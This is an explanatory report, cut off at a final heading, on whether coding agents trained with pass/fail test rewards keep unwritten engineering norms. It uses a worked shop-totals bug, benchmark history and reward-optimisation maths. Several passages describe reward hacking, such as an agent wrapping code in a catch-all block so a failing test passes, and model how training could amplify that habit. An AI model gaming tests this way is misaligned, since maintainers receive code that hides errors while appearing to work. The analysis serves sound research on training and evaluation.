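# Do coding agents inherit the engineering norms that tests leave out?

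## What do tests leave out of good engineering?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands over many steps to complete a task, such as fixing a reported bug. It returns a patch, which lists the lines to remove from the existing files and the lines to add. Developers usually check a patch first by running tests. A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of the code with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. It passes or fails within moments, without human review.

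That makes tests a convenient grader (the process that scores a model's output in training or evaluation). But programmers also hold one another to many standards that no test checks. A coding agent learns first from code that people wrote, which reflects those standards, and then often from rewards that depend only on whether tests pass. It is not obvious which standards the agent ends up with.

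### The benchmark format

Many evaluations of coding agents, and much of their training, follow a format that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SWE-bench*. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 merged requests that resolved a reported issue, changed test files and made at least one failing test pass. The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase from before the fix.

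The benchmark's software then applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the patch and must still pass after it, which guards against fixes that break something else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. The patch succeeds only if every test in both sets passes. The model is not shown these tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

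The reference solution is the developer patch, the change that human developers merged, and it tends to be short. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examined SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers vetted. It found that fixes rated at under 15 minutes of work averaged 5 changed lines, and those rated at 15 minutes to an hour averaged 14. These two groups make up about nine tenths of the tasks. Patch length doesn't affect the score, so a 500-line patch that passes the tests scores the same as a 5-line one.

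The format has other problems. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after auditing 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve reliably. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had serious flaws. For example, some tests required a function name that was not in the issue. Models could also recite some developer patches from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but by July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

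Tests that are too strict reject good code, but for engineering norms it matters more that tests also accept code a careful engineer would not. Researchers call a patch that passes the available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct or acceptable. Brand and Denain point out that such a patch can introduce bugs that the test suite does not cover, and maintainers also reject many passing patches for other reasons.

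Some newer benchmarks try to score more of what a maintainer cares about. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 tasks, each with its own grader, and the graders include conditions based on what a maintainer would refuse to merge. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader had to classify alternative, lazy and adversarial patches correctly before release. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3%, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. These figures don't measure how often models break norms, because Pigott also chose the tasks for their difficulty.

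### How a model gets from text to tests

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text and code. Nobody labels the code as good or bad at this stage. The model learns what code tends to look like, including the care or carelessness that went into it.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction training on a narrower set of examples that show the behaviour the developers want, such as complete sessions in which an agent explores a repository and fixes something. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, used about 9 million examples. Coding-agent sessions made up only 6% of the examples but nearly 20% of the training tokens, because they are long.

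In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts instead of from examples. It tries a task, often several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more likely. The starting model is the model before a given reinforcement learning run. In the coding-agent stage that Chang and colleagues describe, the model issues tens to hundreds of shell commands per task. When it stops, the software runs the task's tests on the final files and returns a pass/fail reward of 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. The model receives no reward for individual steps, and no second model judges the quality of the code.

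Some teams give credit for incomplete solutions without widening what the reward covers. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the reward comes entirely from the task's own checks. An attempt can earn partial credit for the requested behaviour, but it scores zero if it fails even one of 100 pass-to-pass tests.

The training stages do raise test scores. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), one model solved 31.9% of 270 held-out tasks on the first try as a base model, 35.2% after supervised fine-tuning, and 39.6% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. With a reward that also credited how well the model verified its work, it solved 43.0%.

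### Norms outside the task and its tests

A tacit norm is a standard of good engineering that practitioners follow and expect of others but that appears in neither the task nor its tests. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from real agent runs. In one, the model Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. The patch passed all 171 functional checks and included new tests and updated documentation. But it lacked a changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide requires and the task description did not mention.

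In the other case, DeepSeek V4 Flash added chunked text encoding to Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. Tiktoken's existing code repairs a certain kind of malformed text before encoding it, and a comment explains why. The model kept the repair in the existing code, as the task explicitly required. Its changes passed all 18 checks even though it left the repair out of the new code, where the same problem arises.

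"Tacit" norms vary in how explicit they are. Jinja's rule is written down elsewhere, while Tiktoken's exists only as a few lines of code with a comment. Both are specific to one project. Three broader norms hold almost everywhere and are concrete enough to measure.

One norm that tests leave out is keeping changes small. A reviewer has to read every changed line, and each one could break something that worked. Over-editing means changing more code than the task requires while still passing the tests. Tests run the finished code, so they don't measure how much of the file the patch rewrote.

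Safe error handling is another norm that tests leave out. When something goes wrong, the program should stop or report the error near its cause instead of carrying on with an invented value. Tests miss breaches because they mostly use inputs that somebody thought of.

The last norm is efficiency, which means not wasting time or memory. Test inputs tend to be tiny, and almost any method is fast on a list of three items.

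### One bug, three patches

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a list, and a function adds up what each customer has spent:

```python
def totals_by_customer(orders):
    totals = {}
    for order in orders:
        name = order["customer"]
        totals[name] = order["amount"]
    return totals
```

The bug is in the fifth line. A customer's second order replaces the first instead of adding to it, so the total for somebody who spent 5 and then 7 is 7. The fail-to-pass test checks that those two orders total 12. Two pass-to-pass tests cover an empty list and a list with one order each from two customers.

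Patch A changes the faulty line and nothing else:

```python
        totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0) + order["amount"]
```

Patch B makes the same correction and wraps the whole function in a block that catches every error:

```python
def totals_by_customer(orders):
    try:
        totals = {}
        for order in orders:
            name = order["customer"]
            totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0) + order["amount"]
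        return totals
    except Exception:
        return {}
```

Patch C, like A, replaces one line:

```python
        totals[name] = sum(o["amount"] for o in orders if o["customer"] == name)
```

All three pass all the tests, and under a pass/fail reward each would earn 1.0.

A reviewer would have little to say about patch A, except perhaps to suggest a different idiom, but would object to how patch B handles missing data. If one order in ten thousand arrived without an amount, the old function would stop with an error naming the missing field. Patch B would return an empty result, which is also the correct result for a shop that has sold nothing, so the monthly report would show no sales without indicating why. The reviewer would also object to the patch's size. Because of the extra indentation, it adds or removes 13 lines, compared with two for patch A, which makes the one correction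 that matters harder to spot.

Patch C is as small as patch A and handles errors just as well, but it goes through the entire list again for every order, while patch A goes through it only once. With 100 orders, patch C makes 10,000 comparisons, which nobody will notice. With 100,000 orders, it makes ten billion, which takes over eight minutes at twenty million comparisons a second.

Somebody could write tests that catch both faults. One would check that an order without an amount raises an error, and the other that a hundred thousand orders finish within a second. But they would have to think of such tests for every function, and the tests that come with a bug fix mostly cover the bug.

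### Why the norms go unwritten

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of unspoken knowledge. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives several examples. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and people recognise a familiar face at a glance but can describe it only in terms that fit millions of others. Textbook lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have learnt to apply them at the bedside. Explanation helps, but students always have to work out the last part for themselves.

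Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, made a related case about software. His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B had the full program text, extensive documentation and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its main proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and made additions that would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A spotted these problems at once and could suggest simple alternatives within the existing design. Later programmers worked on the compiler without group A's advice, and after about ten years shapeless additions had made the original structure useless.

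Naur concludes that a programmer's real product is a "theory" of the program, an understanding that lets the programmer explain and justify the code and see how a new demand resembles what is already there. A change can usually be made in many ways, "all correct" in their behaviour, but only someone with the theory can tell which ones fit and which are "unintegrated patches". A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) similarly said that an agent's code "worked, but it was obviously the wrong approach".

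Naur relies on a few cases from his own experience and that of people he knew, which seems too little evidence for his strongest claim, that such knowledge could not even in principle be expressed as rules. Teams do write norms down, and *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that they keep all their conventions and prohibitions in a reviewed, versioned specification. An agent could even draft new clauses when a human repeatedly makes the same correction to its work.

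Rules like "don't hide errors" are easy to write down, but their exceptions are harder to specify. A web server should catch nearly any error at its outermost layer, so that one bad request does not take the service down for everyone. A quadratic loop over ten items is harmless and sometimes easier to read. Occasionally the right response to a small bug is to rewrite the module. Experienced reviewers settle such cases quickly and might struggle to explain how. So these norms go unstated partly because colleagues take them for granted, and partly because, as Polanyi and Naur argued, people know things they can't fully put into words.

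Naur argues that newcomers learn the theory of a program by working closely with the people who already have it, and he calls rebuilding it from the documentation alone "strictly impossible". His claim concerns the design of one particular program, of which there is only one example. Small changes, visible errors and sensible loops recur across a vast number of programs, so a model that learns from text has far more examples of them.

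### Knowing, following and keeping a norm

It is easy to run together three different claims about a model and a norm.

The model may *know* the norm, meaning that it prefers patch A when shown the three patches above and can explain what is wrong with the other two. It may also *follow* the norm by default, writing patch A itself when given the bug report and no advice about style. And it may *keep* the norm even when breaking it would raise its score.

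The shop example as it stands cannot test that last claim, because an agent gains nothing by writing a careless patch instead of the careful one. Suppose instead that a test elsewhere in the project crashes because an order reaches the function without an amount, and the agent cannot work out where that order comes from. Patch B's catch-all block would stop the crash and might well make the test pass, so following the norm could mean failing the test. If the agent adds the block just to get the pass, that is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. Patch C in the original example is not reward hacking, because it does the task, though wastefully.

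People can sometimes do things they cannot explain, like Polanyi's cyclist. A language model could easily have the reverse problem and describe good error handling fluently while writing code that ignores it. In the Tiktoken run that He and colleagues describe, a model failed to follow a norm, but the run doesn't show whether the model would have recognised the omission if asked.

The claims therefore need different evidence. Asking a model to review code tests what it knows, and giving it ordinary tasks without hints shows what it does by default. To find out whether it keeps a norm, an experimenter has to make the norm conflict with the score. The result may depend on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for the measured score. More training steps or more attempts per task can increase this pressure. An agent that leaves errors visible after a little training under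 such a conflict might stop doing so after a lot.

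## Does training on human code teach the unstated norms?

If a model acquires engineering norms during pretraining, it learns them from the code itself, much as a newcomer might by reading other people's work, because nobody gives it a list of them. The argument for expecting this is fairly simple and predates coding agents. Researchers were already testing parts of it in 2012, with models that did little more than count short sequences of tokens.

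### The argument for inheritance

Code that survives review should follow the norms more closely than first drafts do, because programmers tidy a change before they show it to anyone, reviewers ask for corrections, and maintainers reject some changes. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) measured some of this filtering in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*. Of 169 randomly chosen code reviews at Microsoft, 38% contained feedback about conventions such as naming and layout. Of 1,000 commits (saved changes) in open-source projects, only 4% made corrections of that kind. The comparison is rough, because the samples come from different organisations and commit messages don't mention every correction, but it fits the researchers' view that programmers fix most breaches before the code enters the repository.

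The next step concerns what pretraining rewards. At each position in a file, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its score over a text of n tokens is the cross-entropy:

H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here aᵢ is the token that appears at position i, so H is the average surprise per token, in bits. Training adjusts the model to lower H. Learning any regularity that helps predict the next token lowers H, whether that regularity is a rule of grammar or a habit of error handling.

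Suppose programmers who read a settings file let a missing-file error surface 90% of the time and silently carry on in the other 10%. A model that gives the two versions equal odds has an average loss of 1 bit at that choice, compared with 0.47 bits for a model that has learned the 90/10 split. Training reduces this loss, so it moves the model towards the common habit without using any tests.

Finally, the model uses the same probabilities when it writes code. If asked for a new program that reads a settings file, the model will usually let the error surface, even if either version would pass the tests. In the shop example, programmers nearly always keep a running total by adding to it, so the model should be more likely to write patch A's line than patch C's repeated pass through the list.

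### Regular code and learned conventions

The argument needs code to have regularities beyond its grammar. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) looked for them with n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a token from the few tokens before it by counting how often each sequence occurs. They trained on 90% of the lines in a collection, tested on the other 10%, and repeated this for ten random splits. For English text, cross-entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token, was about 10 bits per token with no context and levelled off just under 8 as context was added. For ten Java projects it fell much further, to under 2 bits in some cases. Two bits of uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 4 equally likely tokens, compared with 256 for eight bits.

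That gap seems to reflect more than Java's rigid grammar. Hindle and colleagues checked this by training a model on each of ten Java projects and testing it on the other nine. Every model predicted unseen lines of its own project better than lines of the others, though all ten share the same grammar. Each project evidently had its own vocabulary and local patterns, which a model could learn from about 62,000 lines.

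A later comparison, *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018), found that code became more repetitive after the researchers removed the syntactic markers. They also tested kinds of English that take extra effort to write, such as legal text and NASA directives. These were more predictable than ordinary English but less predictable than code. The results suggest that programmers deliberately write repetitive code, but they don't prove it.

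*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), which covered 8,296 bug-fix commits from 10 projects, found that language models assigned significantly lower probability to buggy code. A model that favours common patterns will therefore also tend to avoid bugs, though some common habits are bad.

Allamanis and colleagues divided coding conventions into laws, which a team states and enforces, and mores, which emerge from practice without anyone writing them down. Their tool, Naturalize, learned both from code. To judge a variable's name, it collected the short token sequences around each use, searched the training code for other names that occurred in the same sequences, and ranked the alternatives by how probable they made the code. It made no suggestion when the code showed no clear consensus.

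The researchers tested the model on ten popular Java projects. For each file, they trained it on the rest of the project, without giving it any style rules, and checked whether it could recover the names the developers had chosen. When it made suggestions at half of the possible places, it was 94% accurate for names and 98% accurate for spacing and line breaks.

They also submitted 18 of Naturalize's renamings to five projects, whose developers accepted 14. Developers of JUnit, a testing framework, rejected a change from `e` to `t` because the project had an explicit rule in favour of `e`. Naturalize had learned to suggest `t` from places in JUnit's own code that broke this rule, and the developers corrected those places after the researchers pointed them out.

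Naming and spacing conventions are easy to infer because a few neighbouring tokens usually show them. But whether a function should catch an error can depend on code hundreds of lines away, which a modern language model can take into account and an n-gram model cannot.

### Repair with and without a model of human code

Automated program repair is a natural experiment on whether knowledge of human code adds anything beyond what tests provide. Early repair systems changed a faulty program in many small ways, ran the test suite on each version and kept the patches that passed. Three of them, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, had no learned model of what human patches look like. GenProg's search ranked candidate patches by the number of tests they passed.

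Their reported results looked impressive, with GenProg credited with fixing 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, then examined the patches themselves. Many didn't produce the right output even on the test inputs, because some test scripts checked only whether the program had exited normally. Most of the patches that did pass properly were no better than deleting something:

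| System | Defects attempted | Defects correctly fixed | Plausible patches | Equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 2 | 110 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 2 | 44 | 37 |
| AE | 105 | 3 | 27 | 22 |

That makes 163 of 181 plausible patches across the three systems. A typical one removed a block of code or made a function return early, so the failing behaviour disappeared along with the feature that caused it. Some patches also introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the three systems.

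Human developers rarely fix a feature by removing it. This norm was so obvious that the people who wrote these test suites didn't test for it, and a search guided by tests alone broke the norm most of the time.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, gave the search a model of human patches. Their system, Prophet, learned from changes that developers had made in other open-source projects. It described each candidate patch by a list of features φ, such as whether a new condition checks one of the function's own parameters, and learned a weight for each feature, θ. It then ranked the candidates by a probability:

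P(patch) ∝ (1 − β)^r × exp(φ · θ)

The first factor favours places where the bug probably is, where r is a place's rank on a list of suspects and β is a constant. The second favours changes that resemble successful human patches. Prophet ran the tests on the candidates in the order given by these two factors combined.

One of its cases was a bug in PHP. When a program checked for a character beyond the end of a string, the old code could raise a spurious error instead of returning false. The developers' fix put a condition in front of the error message. Another candidate patch made the function return early, which also silenced the message but skipped the lines that set the function's result. That candidate passed all 6,957 tests because the test for this bug didn't check the result. Prophet's learned weights penalise a return statement inserted before an assignment, so it ranked this candidate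 lower, and the first patch to pass was identical to the developers' fix.

Prophet's candidates included a correct patch for 19 of 69 defects. For 15 of those 19, the first patch to pass the tests was correct. The same was true for 11 defects with SPR, an earlier system that ranked the same candidates by hand-written rules. When Long and Rinard removed the features that describe how a patch uses the program's variables and constants, Prophet's total fell from 15 to 10.

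Comparing Prophet with GenProg directly would be misleading because Prophet also had better candidate patches to choose from. The comparison with SPR holds the candidates fixed, but the margin is only four defects, and people wrote SPR's rules too. Still, tests cannot distinguish a correct patch from incorrect ones that also pass, and patterns from human code in other projects helped Prophet choose, as the inheritance argument requires. However, Prophet had an advantage over a pretrained model because it learned only from successful patches, whereas pretraining includes code of every quality.

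### Bad habits are regularities too

Pretraining also penalises a model for being more careful than the people it learns from. In the settings-file example, a model that matches the true 90/10 split has an average loss of 0.47 bits, while one that gives only 1% probability to silently carrying on has an average loss of 0.68 bits. A pretrained model should therefore reproduce the careless version about one time in ten.

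In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested the security of code written by GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested completions as a programmer typed. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious continuation could create a known security weakness. Of the 1,689 programs that Copilot completed, about 40% were vulnerable. The researchers chose risky situations on purpose, so this rate does not apply to ordinary code. They attribute the failures to Copilot's training on public code, where many bugs are common and outdated practices remain. For example, programmers once considered the MD5 algorithm safe for storing passwords, and the code they wrote then is still online.

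Pearce and colleagues could not check that explanation because Copilot's training data was not available. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Quality In, Quality Out* by changing the training data. They collected 4.4 million public Python functions. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known bad patterns, flagged 4.98% of them. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on the whole set and had it write about 551,000 functions, of which Semgrep flagged 5.85%. When they removed the flagged and syntactically broken functions from the training data and repeated the fine-tuning, the rate fell to 2.16%, and the model solved its tasks about as well as before.

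This is good evidence that bad examples cause bad output, at least during fine-tuning. The model's earlier pretraining on other code may account for some of the remaining 2.16%. The experiment also provides more evidence about security than about the three norms in this report, since 582 of Semgrep's 686 rules concerned security and only 7 concerned performance.

Models can even repeat particular mistakes. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code leading up to each of 546 historical bugs from open-source Java projects. The models ranged from GPT-4o to base models such as StarCoder2, which have had pretraining but little or no further training. On average, a model wrote a line close to the corrected version 151 times and a line close to the buggy version 149 times. Of the buggy lines, 44% matched the original mistake exactly, and for GPT-4o the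 figure was 83%. Perhaps the models had memorised old versions of these well-known projects, or perhaps whatever led the original programmer to make the mistake also led the models to repeat it. Either way, a general tendency to write correct code did not help much where a programmer had already made a mistake.

Making a model larger does not by itself solve this problem, because a model that predicts human code better also predicts its mistakes better. Developers can clean the data or train the model further, but current models have had so much further training that their remaining habits are hard to trace. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviews 114 papers and finds 12 recurring links between faults in training data and faults in generated code, but still lists controlled attribution as an open need.

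The norms a model inherits would also depend on whose code it learns from. Public code includes abandoned experiments and homework as well as carefully reviewed libraries, so matching typical public code would not be enough to meet a professional standard. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), another review, describes a comparison of Java code from four earlier models with reference solutions by professionals. Every model's code had more "smells", meaning patterns that work but tend to cause trouble later, and the gap widened on more complex tasks.

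### What finished files leave out

Even from flawless public code, a model would learn some norms better than others, because a finished file shows little about how it was written. Allamanis and colleagues describe a Microsoft developer who submitted a class with parameters called `res` and `str`. A reviewer said the names were too vague, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings` before the code was accepted. Somebody who reads only the final file sees two good names, but not the rejected ones or the reason for the change. Corrections that programmers make before review leave even less evidence.

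Some explanations reach the training data through documentation, discussions and comments, but they are a small share of it. Improta and colleagues describe DeepSeek-Coder's pretraining data as 87% code, 10% English text from GitHub documentation and the question-and-answer network StackExchange, and 3% Chinese articles. Much of what Naur called the theory of a program never appears in any of these sources.

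The three norms are not equally visible in a code file. Error handling is mostly visible, since a function either catches an error or lets it through. Efficiency is only partly visible, because a reader can see a nested loop but often can't tell whether it will run over ten items or ten million. The size of a change is not visible at all, because a file contains no record of how many lines the last edit touched. A model needs to see changes, such as the revisions that Prophet learned from, to learn that good fixes are usually small. If pretraining were the only influence, it would probably teach models to keep edits small less reliably than it taught them to handle errors, unless the developers included plenty of revision history.

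### Habits that depend on context

A pretrained model's coding habits vary with context, because the probability of each token depends on what comes before it. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested how much the quality of the earlier code matters to Codex, the model family behind Copilot. The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 short programming problems, with mistakes such as counting one step too far. They then gave Codex 158 problems, preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none.

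Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after good ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Instructing it to write correct code anyway helped only a little. The researchers concluded that the model was capable of better code and was continuing the pattern in its prompt. They thought confusion caused by the bugs was unlikely to explain much of the gap, because GitHub is full of similar mistakes.

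Pearce and colleagues saw an even sharper effect when Copilot had to complete a function that removes an email address from a database. The danger was SQL injection, where an attacker hides database commands in ordinary text input. With the basic prompt, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. When the researchers added another database function written safely, none of 18 were. When they made that added function unsafe, 17 of 18 were. These are small numbers from a single task, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. Adding a comment that said somebody had fixed an injection vulnerability did not help, and 12 of 25 completions were vulnerable.

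Context does not always determine what a model writes, however. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) placed the flaw inside the function that the model had to finish. On one set of problems, four early models solved 41% to 55% when the first half of the function was sound, but at most 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. The researchers suspected that the models overlooked the small change and continued with the usual pattern, which no longer worked. The failure also reflects the models' limited ability, so it is a poor guide to what stronger models do.

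*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) found a similar mix of defaults and context when it measured how strongly code models of up to 14 billion parameters lean towards one programming language over another. The models leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 settings with no indication of the language, but followed the prompt in all 45 settings where it named one. Training the models to follow instructions strengthened this pattern by 12% on average. Choosing a language is not an engineering norm, but the result shows that a preference from pretraining can survive later training and still be overridden by context.

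Models also don't copy human habits faithfully. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) paired 787,562 human-written functions with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The AI versions were about half as long, had about half as many branches and resembled one another in style. Some of this probably comes from the set-up, since a short description doesn't mention the odd cases that made the human version grow. Asking for a single answer may also contribute, because a model then tends to give a typical one, which leaves out much of the variety in human code. The AI code also had characteristic faults of its own, such as unused parameters.

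A model therefore learns from human code how likely people are to write one thing or another in a given setting, and later training can shift those odds. This process doesn't single out one standard for the model to apply everywhere. A model that can identify hiding errors as bad practice, and avoids it in well-kept projects, could still do it in a project where everybody else does. Patch A is the natural continuation if the functions around `totals_by_customer` let their errors surface, but the same model becomes more likely to write patch B if those functions all end in a catch-all block that returns an empty result.

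## What should a pass/fail reward do to habits it never scores?

A model already has habits from earlier training when reinforcement learning begins. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the pass/fail reward a standard recipe for training software engineering agents in *CodeLift*. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-RM* that this reward can't distinguish between two attempts that both pass.

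Under a pass/fail reward, a habit that is never scored should become more common if it helps outputs pass and less common if it makes them fail. How far it shifts depends on what else the model can change. The mathematics gives no general reason to expect unscored habits to stay as they were, or to wear away because nothing protects them.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Many training set-ups combine the reward with a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. For a given task, training then maximises

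E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a complete output, r(y) is its reward, π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs of π. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on outputs unlikely under π₀.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the optimum. Treat the probability of each output as a free variable, and require only that the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another must gain nothing, so this quantity has to be the same for every output:

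r(y) − β × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1]

Solving for π gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Physicists have long used the same form under the name of the Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

With a pass/fail reward, exp(r/β) is exp(1/β) for outputs that pass and 1 for outputs that fail. Every passing output gets the same boost, so the passing outputs keep their relative odds. If patches A and C both pass, and the starting model is nine times as likely to write A as C, the optimal model is too.

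A model repeats a habit across many outputs, and some of them fail. Suppose 70% of a model's patches are minimal, like A, and 30% are defensive, like B, which wraps the code in a catch-all block, and that 80% of the minimal patches pass and 90% of the defensive ones do.

| | Minimal | Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs | 70% | 30% |
| Pass rate | 80% | 90% |
| Passing outputs, as a share of all outputs | 56% | 27% |
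| Share of passing outputs | 67.5% | 32.5% |

Keeping only the passing outputs therefore lowers the minimal share from 70% to 67.5%. The optimum under a KL penalty always lies between those two figures. It is 68.5% at β = 1 and approaches 67.5% as β approaches zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves more generally that as β shrinks, the optimum converges to the starting model with its failing outputs filtered out. Of all the distributions that always pass, this one is closest to the starting model.

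If both kinds of patch had the same pass rate, the split would stay at 70/30 for every value of β. But a large difference in pass rates can change a habit a lot, even under this filter. Suppose an agent can't find the source of a crash, so its minimal patches pass 5% of the time, while a catch-all block passes 50% of the time. After filtering, only 19% of the remaining patches are minimal.

### When the model can change only the habit

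The filter changes the habit so little in the main example because the example assumes that training can adjust each output's probability separately. The model can reach a 100% pass rate mostly by dropping the minimal patches that fail, but a real model often can't predict which patches will fail.

At the other extreme, suppose that the model controls only the habit and that there is no KL penalty. The model chooses between minimal and defensive patches, whose pass rates stay fixed at 80% and 90%. It can then raise the reward only by writing more defensive patches.

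The answer now depends on the training algorithm. A convenient one to analyse is natural policy gradient, which measures its steps by how much they change the model's output probabilities instead of its parameters. At each step, it multiplies the probability of each option by exp(step size × expected reward) and rescales, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets out. If p is the defensive share, its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), therefore grow by the difference in pass rates, 0.1, per unit of time:

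log-odds(t) = log(0.3/0.7) + 0.1t ≈ −0.85 + 0.1t

Defensive patches make up half of the total after about 8.5 units of time and 99% after about 54, where one unit is the amount of training over which the step sizes add up to 1. The minimal habit almost disappears, while the overall pass rate rises from 83% to just under 90%.

Evolutionary biologists use the same equation, called the replicator equation, for types of organism that reproduce at different rates. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows the equivalence. Ordinary gradient ascent moves in the same direction but at a different speed. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives a formula under which the log-odds grow by 0.1 × 2p(1 − p) per unit of time, so growth is slower when either habit is rare. Defensive patches would then take 18 units to reach 50% and about 560 to reach 99%. The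 direction can therefore be predicted more safely than the speed.

Restoring the KL penalty would eventually stop the drift, but perhaps not soon enough. If the model controls only the habit, the optimal log-odds of a defensive patch are −0.85 + 0.1/β. With β = 0.1, 54% of patches are defensive, and with β = 0.01, more than 99.9% are. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove more generally, in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, that once the gap in reward is large enough relative to β, even the penalised optimum puts nearly all its probability on one strategy.

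Real training probably falls between these extremes. A model can raise its reward by learning to write better minimal patches, which also narrows the gap in pass rate between minimal and defensive patches. If the gap closes, the drift stops, but the reward doesn't restore the share of minimal patches already lost.

### Evidence that models stay near their start

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the strongest evidence for the milder case in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal success on the new task.

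Reinforcement learning made the models better at the new task and hardly changed their scores on unrelated benchmarks. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning did similarly well on the new task only when they also lost earlier abilities. The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task alone, predicted this loss.

They studied the relationship more closely in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the reward didn't distinguish among those labels, much as tests don't distinguish among patches that pass. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models.

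Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current outputs. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but used a fixed set of outputs, behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a pass/fail reward and no penalty converges to the always-passing policy closest to the starting model. In the worked example, that policy is the filtered split, with 67.5% minimal patches. However, the proof requires a family of models with a particular geometry, which neural networks do not generally have.

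Later work has narrowed the claim. On-policy training alone doesn't keep a model close to its starting point. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that a model moves further when it learns from its own outputs by imitating a better-informed copy of itself than when it is trained on rewards. The distance a model moves also doesn't fully explain how much it forgets. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two methods moved a model by almost exactly the same amount, but it retained 83% of its earlier performance under one and 95% under the other. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found substantial forgetting when they trained models that process images and text on a series of tasks. A KL penalty computed on the current task did not protect performance on earlier ones.

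The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* also test abilities rather than default habits. A model could switch almost entirely to defensive patches and still write a minimal one on request.

A small KL divergence doesn't rule out such a switch either. Going from 30% to 99% defensive patches adds only about 1.1 to the divergence for the whole patch, the same as making the model certain of a single token that used to have a 32% chance. A patch contains many tokens, so a model can reverse one habit and still be close overall to the model it started from.

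### Evidence that training amplifies one style

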